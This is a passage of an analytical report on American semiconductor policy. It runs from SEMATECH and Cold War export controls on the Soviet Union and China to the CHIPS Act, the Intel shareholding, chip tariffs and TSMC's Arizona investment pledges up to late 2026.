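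They used the accounts of 71 chip companies from 1970 to 1993 to compare members with non-members, allowing for each company's usual research spending, its spending the year before, its age and industry-wide changes. Members' research spending fell by between 1 and 1.8 percent of sales relative to that of non-members. At members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, a fall of 1.4 percent of sales is about $300 million a year. They concluded that SEMATECH had mainly reduced duplication of research.

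This does not mean that SEMATECH failed, because members may have learned as much as before for less money. The study included only six of the 14 founders because it covered only companies whose main business was chips. It could not show how SEMATECH affected non-members, and its productivity results were too imprecise to be useful.

Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, dispute Irwin and Klenow's assumption that research done at SEMATECH simply replaced research that members would have done themselves. They describe two companies that must each complete the same three preliminary projects before developing different products. If the companies share the cost of this work, products that neither could afford before may become worth developing, and total research spending may rise. Companies that commit to joint research may also spend less if little of it benefits competitors. A fall in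 spending therefore doesn't establish why companies joined or whether the subsidy was justified.

Flamm and Wang also call the estimated fall only marginally significant, which is a much weaker objection than the one to the interpretation. It seems harsh, because when Irwin and Klenow measured research as a share of sales, their estimates were 2.6 to 3.8 times their standard errors, and economists usually look for a ratio of about 2.

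There is little evidence that SEMATECH caused the American industry's recovery. The dollar fell sharply in the same years, microprocessors became more important than memory, and South Korean and Taiwanese factories began buying American machines. After federal funding ended in 1996, the members kept funding SEMATECH and paid more than before. They evidently found it worthwhile, though it is unclear how much they had needed the subsidy.

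SEMATECH tried to keep some of its results from competitors. It admitted only American-owned companies, and at first toolmakers had to wait a year before selling machines developed with its help to non-members. The toolmakers and the American companies outside SEMATECH objected strongly, and it suspended the waiting period in late 1991. By the early 2000s, five of its 13 members were foreign.

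## Chip export controls from the Cold War to 2018

While the armed forces were buying the first American chips, other officials were trying to keep advanced electronics out of communist countries. They worked from shared lists of forbidden goods but also granted exceptions. For decades, companies complained that they could not tell which exceptions would apply to them. By 2001 officials were privately aiming to keep China's chip factories about two generations behind the best in the world, although the departments responsible denied that this was policy.

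### CoCom's lists and exceptions

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, because they wanted to keep advanced Western goods and know-how out of Soviet hands. CoCom eventually had 17 members. No treaty bound them, but they worked by consensus, so any member could veto another's export of a controlled good, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Export Controls and the Hard Case of China*.

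CoCom's lists set out what members would not sell to the Soviet bloc or China. A member that wanted to sell a listed item for civilian use could ask the others for a one-time exception. These exceptions left plenty of room for diplomacy, even though the lists resembled a doctrine. In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno points out that the United States argued for strict lists but became a leading applicant for exceptions in the 1970s.

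*Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) uses archives from several countries to trace the computer trade with China. After the Korean War, CoCom restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union. It ended this "China differential" in 1957 but introduced a new one in 1969, which covered 42 items. By March 1975, only computers were still covered.

That September an American interagency board refused to let Burroughs sell its B-7700 computer to China because the board considered the machine too sophisticated. When Deng Xiaoping complained to President Ford in December, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger replied that American policy did not allow computers capable of ten million operations per second to go to either China or the Soviet Union.

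But in October 1976 the United States allowed an American company's French subsidiary to sell China a Cyber 172, which Gong describes as equally sophisticated. Officials' technical reason was that the B-7700 had many possible uses and China would not accept the inspections they wanted, whereas the buyer of the Cyber 172 would use it only to process seismic data for offshore oil exploration. The French government had also been pressing for a decision for a year, and American officials called the sale a gesture of support for China's new leaders after Mao Zedong's death the month before. The technical distinction may have been sincere, but it depended on the buyer's stated purpose, which officials had good diplomatic reasons to accept.

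### The Bucy report

Earlier that year a Pentagon advisory panel had warned against relying on statements of this kind. J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments chaired the panel, and Gordon Moore of Intel served on its semiconductor subcommittee. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), argued that the government should worry much less about finished products and much more about the knowledge needed to design and manufacture them. A country that learns to make computers gains more than it would by buying one, because it can build on that knowledge and nobody can take it back.

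The panel ranked 17 ways of transferring technology in four industries. Complete factories, joint ventures and licences with extensive teaching ranked at the top. Product sales without detailed operating information ranked near the bottom, because taking a product apart rarely shows how to make it. The panel also singled out "keystone" equipment, the specialised machine that completes a production line. If everything else on the line is general-purpose, controlling that one machine can prevent the line from working.

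Its advice on timing was less absolute. When both countries are improving the same technology in small steps, the follower will eventually catch up, so officials should weigh what the follower would gain by buying now against what it would soon develop itself. When the United States has made a conceptual leap, officials should refuse to export any of the elements that made it possible.

The Defense Science Board also criticised "cumbersome case-by-case analysis" of applications. It wanted the Pentagon to set objectives for each important technology in advance, so that officials could approve routine sales quickly and focus on the dangerous ones. It also recommended listing in advance any Soviet-bloc technology worth having in exchange, because otherwise people could use vague claims of a "quid pro quo" to get around the controls. A similar list in 2025 would have made it easier to judge whether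 H20 chips were a fair exchange for magnets.

The panel's industry members stood to gain from freer product sales. Their companies also stood to gain from limits on selling know-how, since they complained that some firms were selling what competitors considered trade secrets. But their main argument holds up well, and the October 2022 rule follows it closely by restricting chipmaking machines and the Americans who help run them.

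Both sides of the dispute over selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China can find support in the report. Those who would sell the chips but not the machines to make them are applying the panel's general preference for controlling know-how over products. Supporters of a ban can reply that the panel still wanted to control products with significant military utility, and to judge them by performance. AI chips also blur the distinction between a product and the means of production, because customers use them to develop new AI.

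### Tighter for Moscow, looser for Beijing

In the 1980s the United States moved to tighten technology export controls on the Soviet Union and loosen them for China. The Congressional Research Service (1982) listed complete industrial processes for microelectronics among the technologies at issue with the Soviet Union. President Reagan proposed stronger export controls, more action against industrial espionage and a longer list of critical technologies.

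In November 1983 the same administration announced that it would license more technology for China, including more advanced technology. It moved China into the regulatory group that included the NATO countries, according to *United States Policy Regarding Technology Transfer to the People's Republic of China*. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987), written for Congress, explains that Washington saw China as a strategic asset against the Soviet Union but remained cautious about the most sensitive technology.

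Cold War export policy toward China followed a doctrine based more on alliances than on technology. A machine considered too dangerous to sell to the Soviet Union could be acceptable to sell to China because the two countries were rivals. The policy also made China's access depend on politics. After the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, the United States stopped supporting further relaxation of CoCom's controls on China.

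A proposal in the CIA's declassified files aimed to make export decisions on China more predictable. For each controlled item, the Commerce Department would publish a "green line" showing the level of technology that officials could approve and a "red line" above which they would be inclined to refuse. It would update both lines every year. Officials would still have had to judge the cases in between, but companies would have had a rough idea of which exports were likely to be approved.

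### The effect on Soviet chips

Historians generally attribute the Soviet lag in chips to more than export controls. In *Chip War* (2022), Chris Miller blames much of it on the Soviet decision to copy American designs. By the time Soviet engineers could reproduce a chip, American companies had moved on to a better one. Spies could steal a chip or even a machine, but not the experience needed to make chips reliably in large numbers. Miller cites a 1985 CIA study that found Soviet copies of American microprocessors were about five years behind the originals.

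This supports the Bucy panel's view of what was worth protecting. The controls also denied Soviet factories legal access to machines, spare parts and foreign engineers who could have taught them. But Soviet chipmakers also had few civilian customers and little competition, and nobody can observe how they would have done without the controls.

To measure the benefits of the controls, the Pentagon estimated how much the Soviet military would save if it could get the forbidden technology. *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the estimate was $500 million to $1 billion a year, and that the Pentagon expected the United States to have to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to match the resulting gains. Both ends of the second range are exactly 14.6 times those of the first, so the larger figures seem to be the smaller ones multiplied by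 a constant and add little evidence of their own.

A 1987 study by the National Academies estimated the West's technological lead over the Soviet Union at five to ten years. The study supported cooperation with allies to deny the Soviet bloc militarily useful technology, but it also called for clearer policy and more attention to the health of Western economies.

China later had advantages that the Soviet Union lacked, including a huge export industry, foreign investment and engineers trained in American universities. The Soviet case is therefore weak evidence that controls alone could keep China behind.

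### Wassenaar and faster computers

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the collapse of the Soviet bloc it was created to contain. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 with Russia among its members. Wassenaar also has lists of sensitive goods, but each government decides for itself what to license, and no member can veto another's sale.

In a 1998 case, the United States refused to let Emcore, a New Jersey company, sell a Chinese research institute a machine for making specialised semiconductors, because it feared military use. The institute bought an equivalent machine from Aixtron, a German company. Washington protested to the German government, but the Wassenaar Arrangement had no rule against approving a sale that another member had refused.

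American officials also struggled to control computers, whose speed they measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. This measure, like the later TPP, took account of the bit length of the numbers. From January 1996, exporters generally needed a licence to sell computers rated above 7,000 to civilian buyers in China, or above 2,000 to military buyers there. President Clinton announced a limit of 85,000 in January 2001, and President George W. Bush raised it to 190,000 a year later.

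The civilian limit had risen 27-fold in six years, equivalent to doubling about every 15 months. Presidents changed it "on the basis of technological advances", according to the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office. There was a practical case for raising it, because requiring licences for computers widely sold in shops wastes officials' time, and a buyer could connect several permitted computers to get the power of a forbidden one.

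But a limit that follows the market does not show how much computing power would help a foreign army. The General Accounting Office testified in February 2000 that members of Congress doubted the rationale for relaxing the controls. Raising the limit with the market could preserve the US lead while letting China's absolute capability grow quickly. BIS did the opposite in 2023 by leaving its speed limit for AI chips unchanged.

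### The two-generation practice

The best evidence on how officials judged exports to China's chip factories comes from a General Accounting Office (2002) report, *Rapid Advances in China's Semiconductor Industry*. The office's auditors spoke to more than 170 people and visited factories in China.

In March 2001 the head of export administration at the Commerce Department and a senior Pentagon official said that the government used its controls to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the best commercial factories. They acknowledged that nobody had written this down. Under the regulations, by contrast, officials would consider each application individually and generally approve exports to China, except for items that would contribute directly and significantly to fields such as electronic warfare and air superiority.

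The auditors found that the practice was failing. They measured progress by the size of a chip's smallest features, in microns (millionths of a metre), and counted each reduction of about 28 percent as a new generation. The last column applies that definition to their figures.

| Year | China | United States | Gap in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 | 4.9 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 | 6.5 |
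| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.0 |

The General Accounting Office reported that the gap had narrowed since 1986, but by this calculation it first widened and then closed very quickly after the mid-1990s. CoCom had just ended, which might explain the change, but foreign companies were also starting to invest heavily. Five of China's eight newest chip factories were joint ventures with foreign firms, and the other three were foreign-funded.

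The Commerce, Defense and State departments rejected the report's premise that the US had a policy of keeping China two generations behind. They wrote that the only policy was the case-by-case one in the regulations. But Commerce's detailed comments said that "certain exports" of chipmaking equipment were limited to two generations behind the state of the art. Commerce added that officials had often approved more advanced equipment for American companies' wholly owned Chinese subsidiaries, much as BIS later made exceptions for Samsung and TSMC.

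Defense also disputed the figures, saying that SMIC, then a new company, had reached only 0.25 microns in 2001, which would put China two generations behind. In effect, the department was arguing that the government had roughly met this target, even though the government denied having it. State cited a licence for Motorola's factory in Tianjin as evidence that no such target existed, but the auditors replied that the factory's 0.25-micron equipment was exactly two generations behind.

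Officials approved 64.6 percent of applications for chipmaking equipment for China in fiscal years 1997 to 2000. They formally denied only 0.4 percent by value, but could also return applications without a decision. Licences often restricted what chips a factory could make and who could buy them. But American officials in China had not checked how any chipmaking equipment was being used in the previous five years, partly because the Chinese government controlled the inspection schedule.

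No one had worked out why the gap should be two generations, either. Commerce had not completed a study of foreign availability for this equipment since 1987. The department said no company had asked for one, and companies said they had not asked because the last one had taken years and was out of date when it appeared. The military importance of the gap was also unclear. The new F-22 fighter used a processor with 0.8-micron features, far cruder than those Chinese factories could already make.

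The State Department had a good reply to the charge of failure, arguing that without controls China would probably have obtained better equipment sooner and with fewer restrictions. The auditors declined to speculate about that. Their evidence shows that the government missed its target, but not that the controls had no effect.

The two-generation practice had an aim and a rough rule, but officials neither published it nor applied it consistently, so it was at most a partial doctrine. It doesn't look like bargaining with Beijing either, since the report gives no sign that China offered anything for the approvals. An unwritten target may have suited both of the coalitions Meijer describes, because hawks could cite it against a sale and their opponents could cite regulations that favoured approval. Sullivan publicly rejected the old approach in 2022, twenty years after three departments had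 denied that it was policy.

### From 2002 to 2018

The auditors recommended that the departments reassess their policy and write it down. The departments refused, saying that their existing practices were sufficient. In 2007 Commerce created the validated end-user programme, which it later used for the Korean and Taiwanese plants in China. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office warned that problems with the programme might limit Commerce's ability to ensure that factories used the equipment as intended.

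Foreign availability became harder to ignore as China began making some of its own machines. In 2015, after the equipment industry petitioned it, BIS found that a Chinese company could supply a type of etching machine comparable to the controlled American ones.

BIS was much stricter that year about supercomputers. It put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List because of their suspected work on nuclear weapons. This stopped Intel from supplying chips to upgrade a Chinese machine that was then the world's fastest. In June 2016 China took first place again with a new computer that used Chinese processors. The ban probably strengthened support for those processors, but Chinese engineers had begun the programme years earlier.

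The controls still had a weak legal basis. The Export Administration Act of 1979 had lapsed in August 2001, and presidents had kept the regulations in force by repeatedly declaring an emergency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 replaced the 1979 act. Congress also ordered the executive branch to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that needed control, much as the Bucy panel had asked the Pentagon to do in 1976.

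## Subsidies, tariffs and government shareholdings since 2022, and how the periods compare

In August 2022, two months before BIS issued its first broad chip controls on China, President Biden signed a law that paid companies to make chips in the United States. Esposito and Sergi treat the subsidies and the controls as parts of one policy, which held China back while rebuilding American manufacturing. The Trump administration has kept most of the factory subsidies, but it asks for different things in return, including shares in some of the companies. It has also used tariffs to push chipmakers to build in America.

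### The CHIPS and Science Act

The American share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from about 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The CHIPS and Science Act was meant to reverse this decline. It provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for factories, according to The Washington Times. Another $11 billion went to the Commerce Department for research, and the rest paid for smaller programmes, mostly in defence.

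The Act also created a tax credit worth 25 percent of what a company spends on a chip factory and its equipment, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. Any company that meets the conditions can claim it, so officials have little to negotiate. On a $20 billion factory, the credit could be worth $7 billion, more than the $6.6 billion grant that TSMC received for three factories.

Commerce negotiated the grants with one company at a time. An applicant first signed a preliminary agreement, officials then examined its finances and plans, and the two sides settled a final contract. The process was slow, and Commerce did not announce the first final award until September 2024. By the end of January 2025 it had promised 19 companies $30.7 billion for 40 projects. The Government Accountability Office's audit *Semiconductors* (2026) explains that Commerce pays as a company meets milestones set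 for each project, such as installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. For 27 of the 40 projects, the company also agreed to share profits above a set threshold with the government.

The law bars a company that receives an award from materially expanding its chip manufacturing in China for ten years, with exceptions mainly for older types of chip. If the company does expand in breach of this, Commerce can reclaim the whole award. Rules from 2023 set the limit on expansion at 5 percent of an existing plant's capacity, or 10 percent for a plant that makes older chips.

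TSMC and Samsung both accepted awards, so these limits apply to companies whose Chinese plants BIS had exempted from much of the October 2022 rule. The government in effect paid them to accept something like the cap on growth that Estevez had suggested in 2023, so the awards served the denial doctrine even though they were a bargain.

### Renegotiated grants and the Intel shareholding

In March 2025 Trump told Congress to "get rid of" the Act, arguing that tariffs would make companies build in America without subsidies. Lutnick took a milder position in June, telling senators that grants should cover "4% or less" of a project's cost. Only two of the 40 projects had grants of 5 percent or less, and Samsung's was 12.8 percent.

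A company can meet Lutnick's test without giving up any money, by promising to invest more. TSMC's $6.6 billion was about 10 percent of its original $65 billion plan but only 2.5 percent of the $265 billion the company now says it will spend. Micron also promised to invest more, and Commerce increased its grant by $275 million. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the government had publicly cancelled or reduced.

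Intel's contract changed much more. In August 2025 the government agreed to release $8.9 billion to the company in return for 9.9 percent of its shares. The money included $5.7 billion not yet paid from Intel's grant for factories and $3.2 billion from a separate programme for secure military chips. The government can buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51 percent. Intel's finance chief said the deal was intended to discourage the company from selling that business.

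In exchange for the shares, Commerce removed every milestone that Intel had not yet met. Under the new terms, the six projects counted as complete once Intel had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. It had already spent that much, so Commerce declared all six complete on the day it changed the contract. Earlier that year, Intel had delayed the opening of its Ohio factories until 2030, according to Global Construction Review.

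By April 2026 Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion in factory grants, 60 percent of it to Intel. Intel no longer has to finish any particular factory to keep the money.

Supporters of the deal can argue that Intel needed cash in 2025, not in 2030, and that no other American company could make the most advanced processors. The government, as a shareholder, also gains if Intel recovers, while an ordinary grant would bring it nothing. But if the aim was more American factories, the milestones served it better. The shareholding also gives the government a conflict of interest. In 2024 the Commerce Department revoked Intel's licence to sell laptop chips to Huawei, and a similar decision now would reduce the value of the government's shares.

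Commerce did not demand equity from every grant recipient. GlobalFoundries said in August 2025 that the government had taken no stake in it. But the department now considers equity when it sets the size of new awards. USA Rare Earth, which plans a Texas mine and magnet factories, gave Commerce shares worth $277 million in exchange for a grant of the same amount.

Of the $765 million in factory grants that Commerce awarded between August 2025 and mid-July 2026, $537 million went to three companies that mine or refine minerals or make magnets. This is a sensible response to the shortages that helped China win concessions in 2025. The plants will take years to build, but if they succeed, a future president will have less need to relax chip controls in exchange for magnets.

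Research has suffered most. Commerce cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion set aside for research, mainly a $7.4 billion award to Natcast, a non-profit that was to run a national research centre. The department said officials had set up Natcast illegally. GAO estimates that Commerce lost at least two years of planning through the change, and found that it had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements. Natcast had signed up 200 companies and universities for shared facilities, much as SEMATECH had brought chipmakers together in 1987. Commerce has since put $900 million of research money into three individual companies, and will receive equity in each.

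### Tariffs on chips

Trump's section 232 proclamation of January 2026 gives the US government its 25 percent share of H200 sales but taxes few other chips. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, lists seven exceptions, the most important of which is for American data centres.

Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that importers paid no meaningful tariff on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026. A full 25 percent duty would have been nearly $36 billion. By comparison, 25 percent of the $2.4 billion of H200s that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October is about $600 million. So far the tariff has been much more effective as a charge on exports to China than as an incentive to make chips in the United States.

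The threat of a wider tariff may have had more influence. The proclamation allows for duties on all semiconductors, chipmaking equipment and products that contain chips. Commerce was due to report by 1 July on whether to keep the data-centre exception, but had not published the report by late August. That month the administration was considering extending the tariff to laptops, game consoles and servers (Tom's Hardware, *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*). In September Lutnick promised a "targeted" policy under which companies that manufacture in America would pay nothing, The Korea Times reported. The administration seems not to have imposed a wider chip tariff by early December.

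The administration has good reason to hesitate, because a tariff on servers would slow the growth of American computing power, which both the denial and dependence doctrines are meant to protect. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a lobby group, estimated that ending the exception would cost the economy $90 billion a year and lead companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned data-centre capacity. Its members would pay the tariff, so the estimate may be high.

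Trump did act on one raw material. In August he set minimum prices and a 15 percent tariff for products made from polysilicon, which is used in both chips and solar panels and comes mainly from China, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump unveils trade actions to compete with China on solar and chips* (2026). The 1986 agreement with Japan also set minimum prices, and American computer makers bore the cost. This time some of the cost could fall on chip factories the government is subsidising.

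### What the investment pledges show

TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona four times since 2020, and each announcement came close to some change in American policy.

| Date | TSMC's total pledge | American policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | BIS restricts chips that foundries make to Huawei's designs |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | The CHIPS Act is four months old |
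| April 2024 | $65 billion | Commerce offers TSMC a preliminary grant |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Trump threatens tariffs on chips |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | The narrow tariff is in force, and Taiwan has signed an investment deal |

Lutnick credits tariffs for the 2025 increase, saying TSMC "never would have done it" without them, according to Daily Caller News Foundation. Fortune (2025) reported that TSMC and Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, attributed it to customer demand, not American pressure. Both sides had reasons to favor their own explanations, since Lutnick wanted credit for the policy and Lai did not want to appear to be giving away Taiwan's most important industry.

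TSMC's pledge had already grown more than fivefold before Trump returned to office, so tariffs can't explain all of it. Demand for AI chips was also rising very fast in 2025 and 2026, and TSMC's largest customers are American. But the $100 billion increase in March 2025 was far larger than any before it, and a company facing a tariff threat had good reason to announce its plans early and make them sound as large as possible. The threat probably affected the size and timing of the announcement more than the number of factories TSMC will eventually build.

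In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan agreed to a deal covering $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring over other parts of the supply chain, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Commerce also attributes TSMC's extra $100 billion in July to that deal. Adding the Taiwan and TSMC totals would therefore count some of the same factories twice.

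Even the people announcing the pledges can get the totals wrong. On 4 December 2026, at a groundbreaking ceremony for the fifth phase of the Arizona site, TSMC's chairman mentioned an additional $100 billion, and Trump said the total was now $365 billion. TSMC then explained that this was the same $100 billion it had announced in July and that the total was still $265 billion, according to KSEV Radio's *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

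Some construction is already behind the pledges. TSMC's first Arizona factory has been in volume production since late 2024, and in 2026 the company announced that it was starting work on an advanced packaging plant, according to *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona* (Pollard and Brown, 2026). The timing of the December ceremony may be partly due to tax law, because the 35 percent credit is available only for projects that begin construction before 31 December 2026.

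### Industrial aims inside export controls

The January 2026 rule on the H200 made industrial policy part of an export licence by requiring a certificate to protect American supply. The certificate has some connection to security, because a chip that goes to China instead of the United States adds to Chinese computing power and reduces American computing power. But to check the certificate, BIS has to judge how Nvidia and TSMC plan their production.

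Thomas Howell, writing for CSIS, objects to this in principle. He argues that controls that began with narrow security aims now also raise revenue, serve trade negotiators and promote industry. He compares this with the mid-twentieth century, when federal agencies regulated the prices and operations of transport and telephone companies. The government began to abandon that regulation in the 1970s because markets did better.

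The comparison is a little unfair because the H200 rule sets no prices and affects only sales to China. If Howell is also right that the H200 does not compete with Nvidia's newest chips for manufacturing capacity, Nvidia can sign the certificate at almost no cost.

His objection is more persuasive when applied to the Commerce Department's powers as a whole. The department licenses a company's exports, pays its grants, investigates whether to tax its imports and, in Intel's case, holds its shares. A chipmaker that refuses one request has to consider how the department might use its other powers, even if no official makes a threat. Congress gave Commerce most of these powers in separate laws, for separate purposes.

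### How the periods compare

The table compares American support for the chip industry before 2000 with the three approaches to China. It leaves out the Cold War export controls, which officials ran largely separately from that support.

| | Support and trade agreements before 2000 | Denial doctrine | Dependence doctrine | Bargained controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Better weapons, then recovery from Japanese competition | The largest possible lead over China | Chinese developers who keep using American technology | Minerals, money, purchases or goodwill |
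| Main tool | Military orders, price floors, a market-share target, joint research | Fixed limits on chips and machines | Licences for older chips | Controls that officials can lift |
| Target | An ally, Japan | A rival, with pressure on allies to join | A rival | A rival, but also friendly governments and companies |
| American firms | Chipmakers gain; computer makers pay more | Lose Chinese sales; some receive subsidies | Keep some Chinese sales | Sell if the President agrees, sometimes for a fee |
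| Source of money | Taxpayers and chip buyers | Taxpayers, and companies' lost sales | Chinese customers | Exporters and their Chinese customers |
| Who decides | The armed forces; later Commerce and the trade office | The White House sets the aim and BIS the limits | The President and Commerce | The President and a few cabinet members |

Some of these contrasts are weaker than they look. Deals with single companies long predate the Trump administration, though many people regard them as its invention. Under the 1986 agreement, the Commerce Department set a separate minimum price for each Japanese company. In 1993 the government turned down a settlement with South Korea because Micron opposed it. Biden's officials negotiated milestones and profit shares factory by factory. Secrecy also has a precedent, since the US Trade Representative's office hid Japan's letter about market share even from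 other agencies.

The government has also owned shares in manufacturers before. It received warrants in Chrysler in 1980 and held most of General Motors in 2009, but Chrysler had been close to collapse and General Motors had gone bankrupt. Intel was losing money in 2025 but could still pay its bills. It seems to be new for the government to take shares in a working chipmaker in place of conditions that Congress's programme had attached to the money.

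The government's demands in these deals have also changed. Earlier agreements mostly required companies to do something with chips, such as share a design with a second supplier, report costs or finish a factory. Nvidia's 15 percent was simply a payment for permission to sell. Money still flows mainly from Washington to the industry, though. Even if the government collects $600 million on a quarter's H200 sales, it has paid chipmakers more than twenty times as much in grants.

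The evidence supports the distinction between Japan as an ally and China as a rival. Japan depended on the United States for its defence and could do little when Reagan imposed tariffs in 1987. China responded to the affiliates rule within ten days by threatening the supply of rare earths. Like the 1986 agreement, the dependence doctrine aims to get American chips into a foreign market whose government favours its own producers. But Japan acknowledged a figure of 20 percent, while China has made no similar promise and has turned away chips that the United States was willing to sell.

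In the 1960s the US government was American chipmakers' main customer, and they had almost no Soviet sales to lose, so officials could support the industry and restrict its exports with little conflict between the two. China is now one of the largest markets for the companies the government wants to strengthen, and every export sale that US officials block takes away revenue those companies could have spent on developing their next chips.
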